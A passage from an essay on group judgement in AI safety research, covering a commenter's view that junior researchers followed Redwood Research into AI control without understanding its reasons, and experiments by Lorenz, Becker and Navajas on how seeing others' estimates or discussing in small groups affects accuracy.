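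A commenter on Ngo's post thought AI safety had the worst of both arrangements, with nobody in charge and junior researchers copying whatever the most admired people were doing. The commenter's example was Redwood Research, which works on AI control, meaning ways to prevent a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. The commenter thought many junior people had wasted their time on control because they didn't understand Redwood's reasons for choosing it, and that they might have done better to spend six weeks reading Redwood's arguments and two weeks writing proposals before building anything.

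The commenter also imagined merging about ten safety organisations under one boss, but wasn't sure this would be an improvement. A merger would make it easier to divide up the work, but a mistake by the boss would affect all ten. The eight weeks of reading and writing would take much less effort than a merger, and would give Redwood some newcomers who could tell it when its reasons no longer applied.

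### Experiments on group judgement

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich estimated facts such as Switzerland's population density, then revised their answers several times. Students who saw one another's estimates gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. This supports Benson-Tilsen's advice to report one's first estimate as well as the revised one.

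Joshua Becker and colleagues found in 2017 that when everyone saw a few other people's answers and nobody was more visible than anyone else, the group's average answer became more accurate, because the people furthest from the truth tended to revise the most. When one person was visible to everybody, the average moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was right. A community in which everyone reads the same few writers looks more like the second arrangement.

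Discussion can also help. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues published an experiment with a live audience of more than 5,000 people in Buenos Aires, who answered questions such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Some then discussed the questions in groups of five and agreed on answers. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers.

These questions had known answers and nobody's career depended on them, so the results may not carry over to AI strategy. But they suggest an easy way for a funder to get advice about an AI company. She could ask several small groups to discuss it separately, and collect their conclusions before any group hears the views of the others or of the best-known person in the field.
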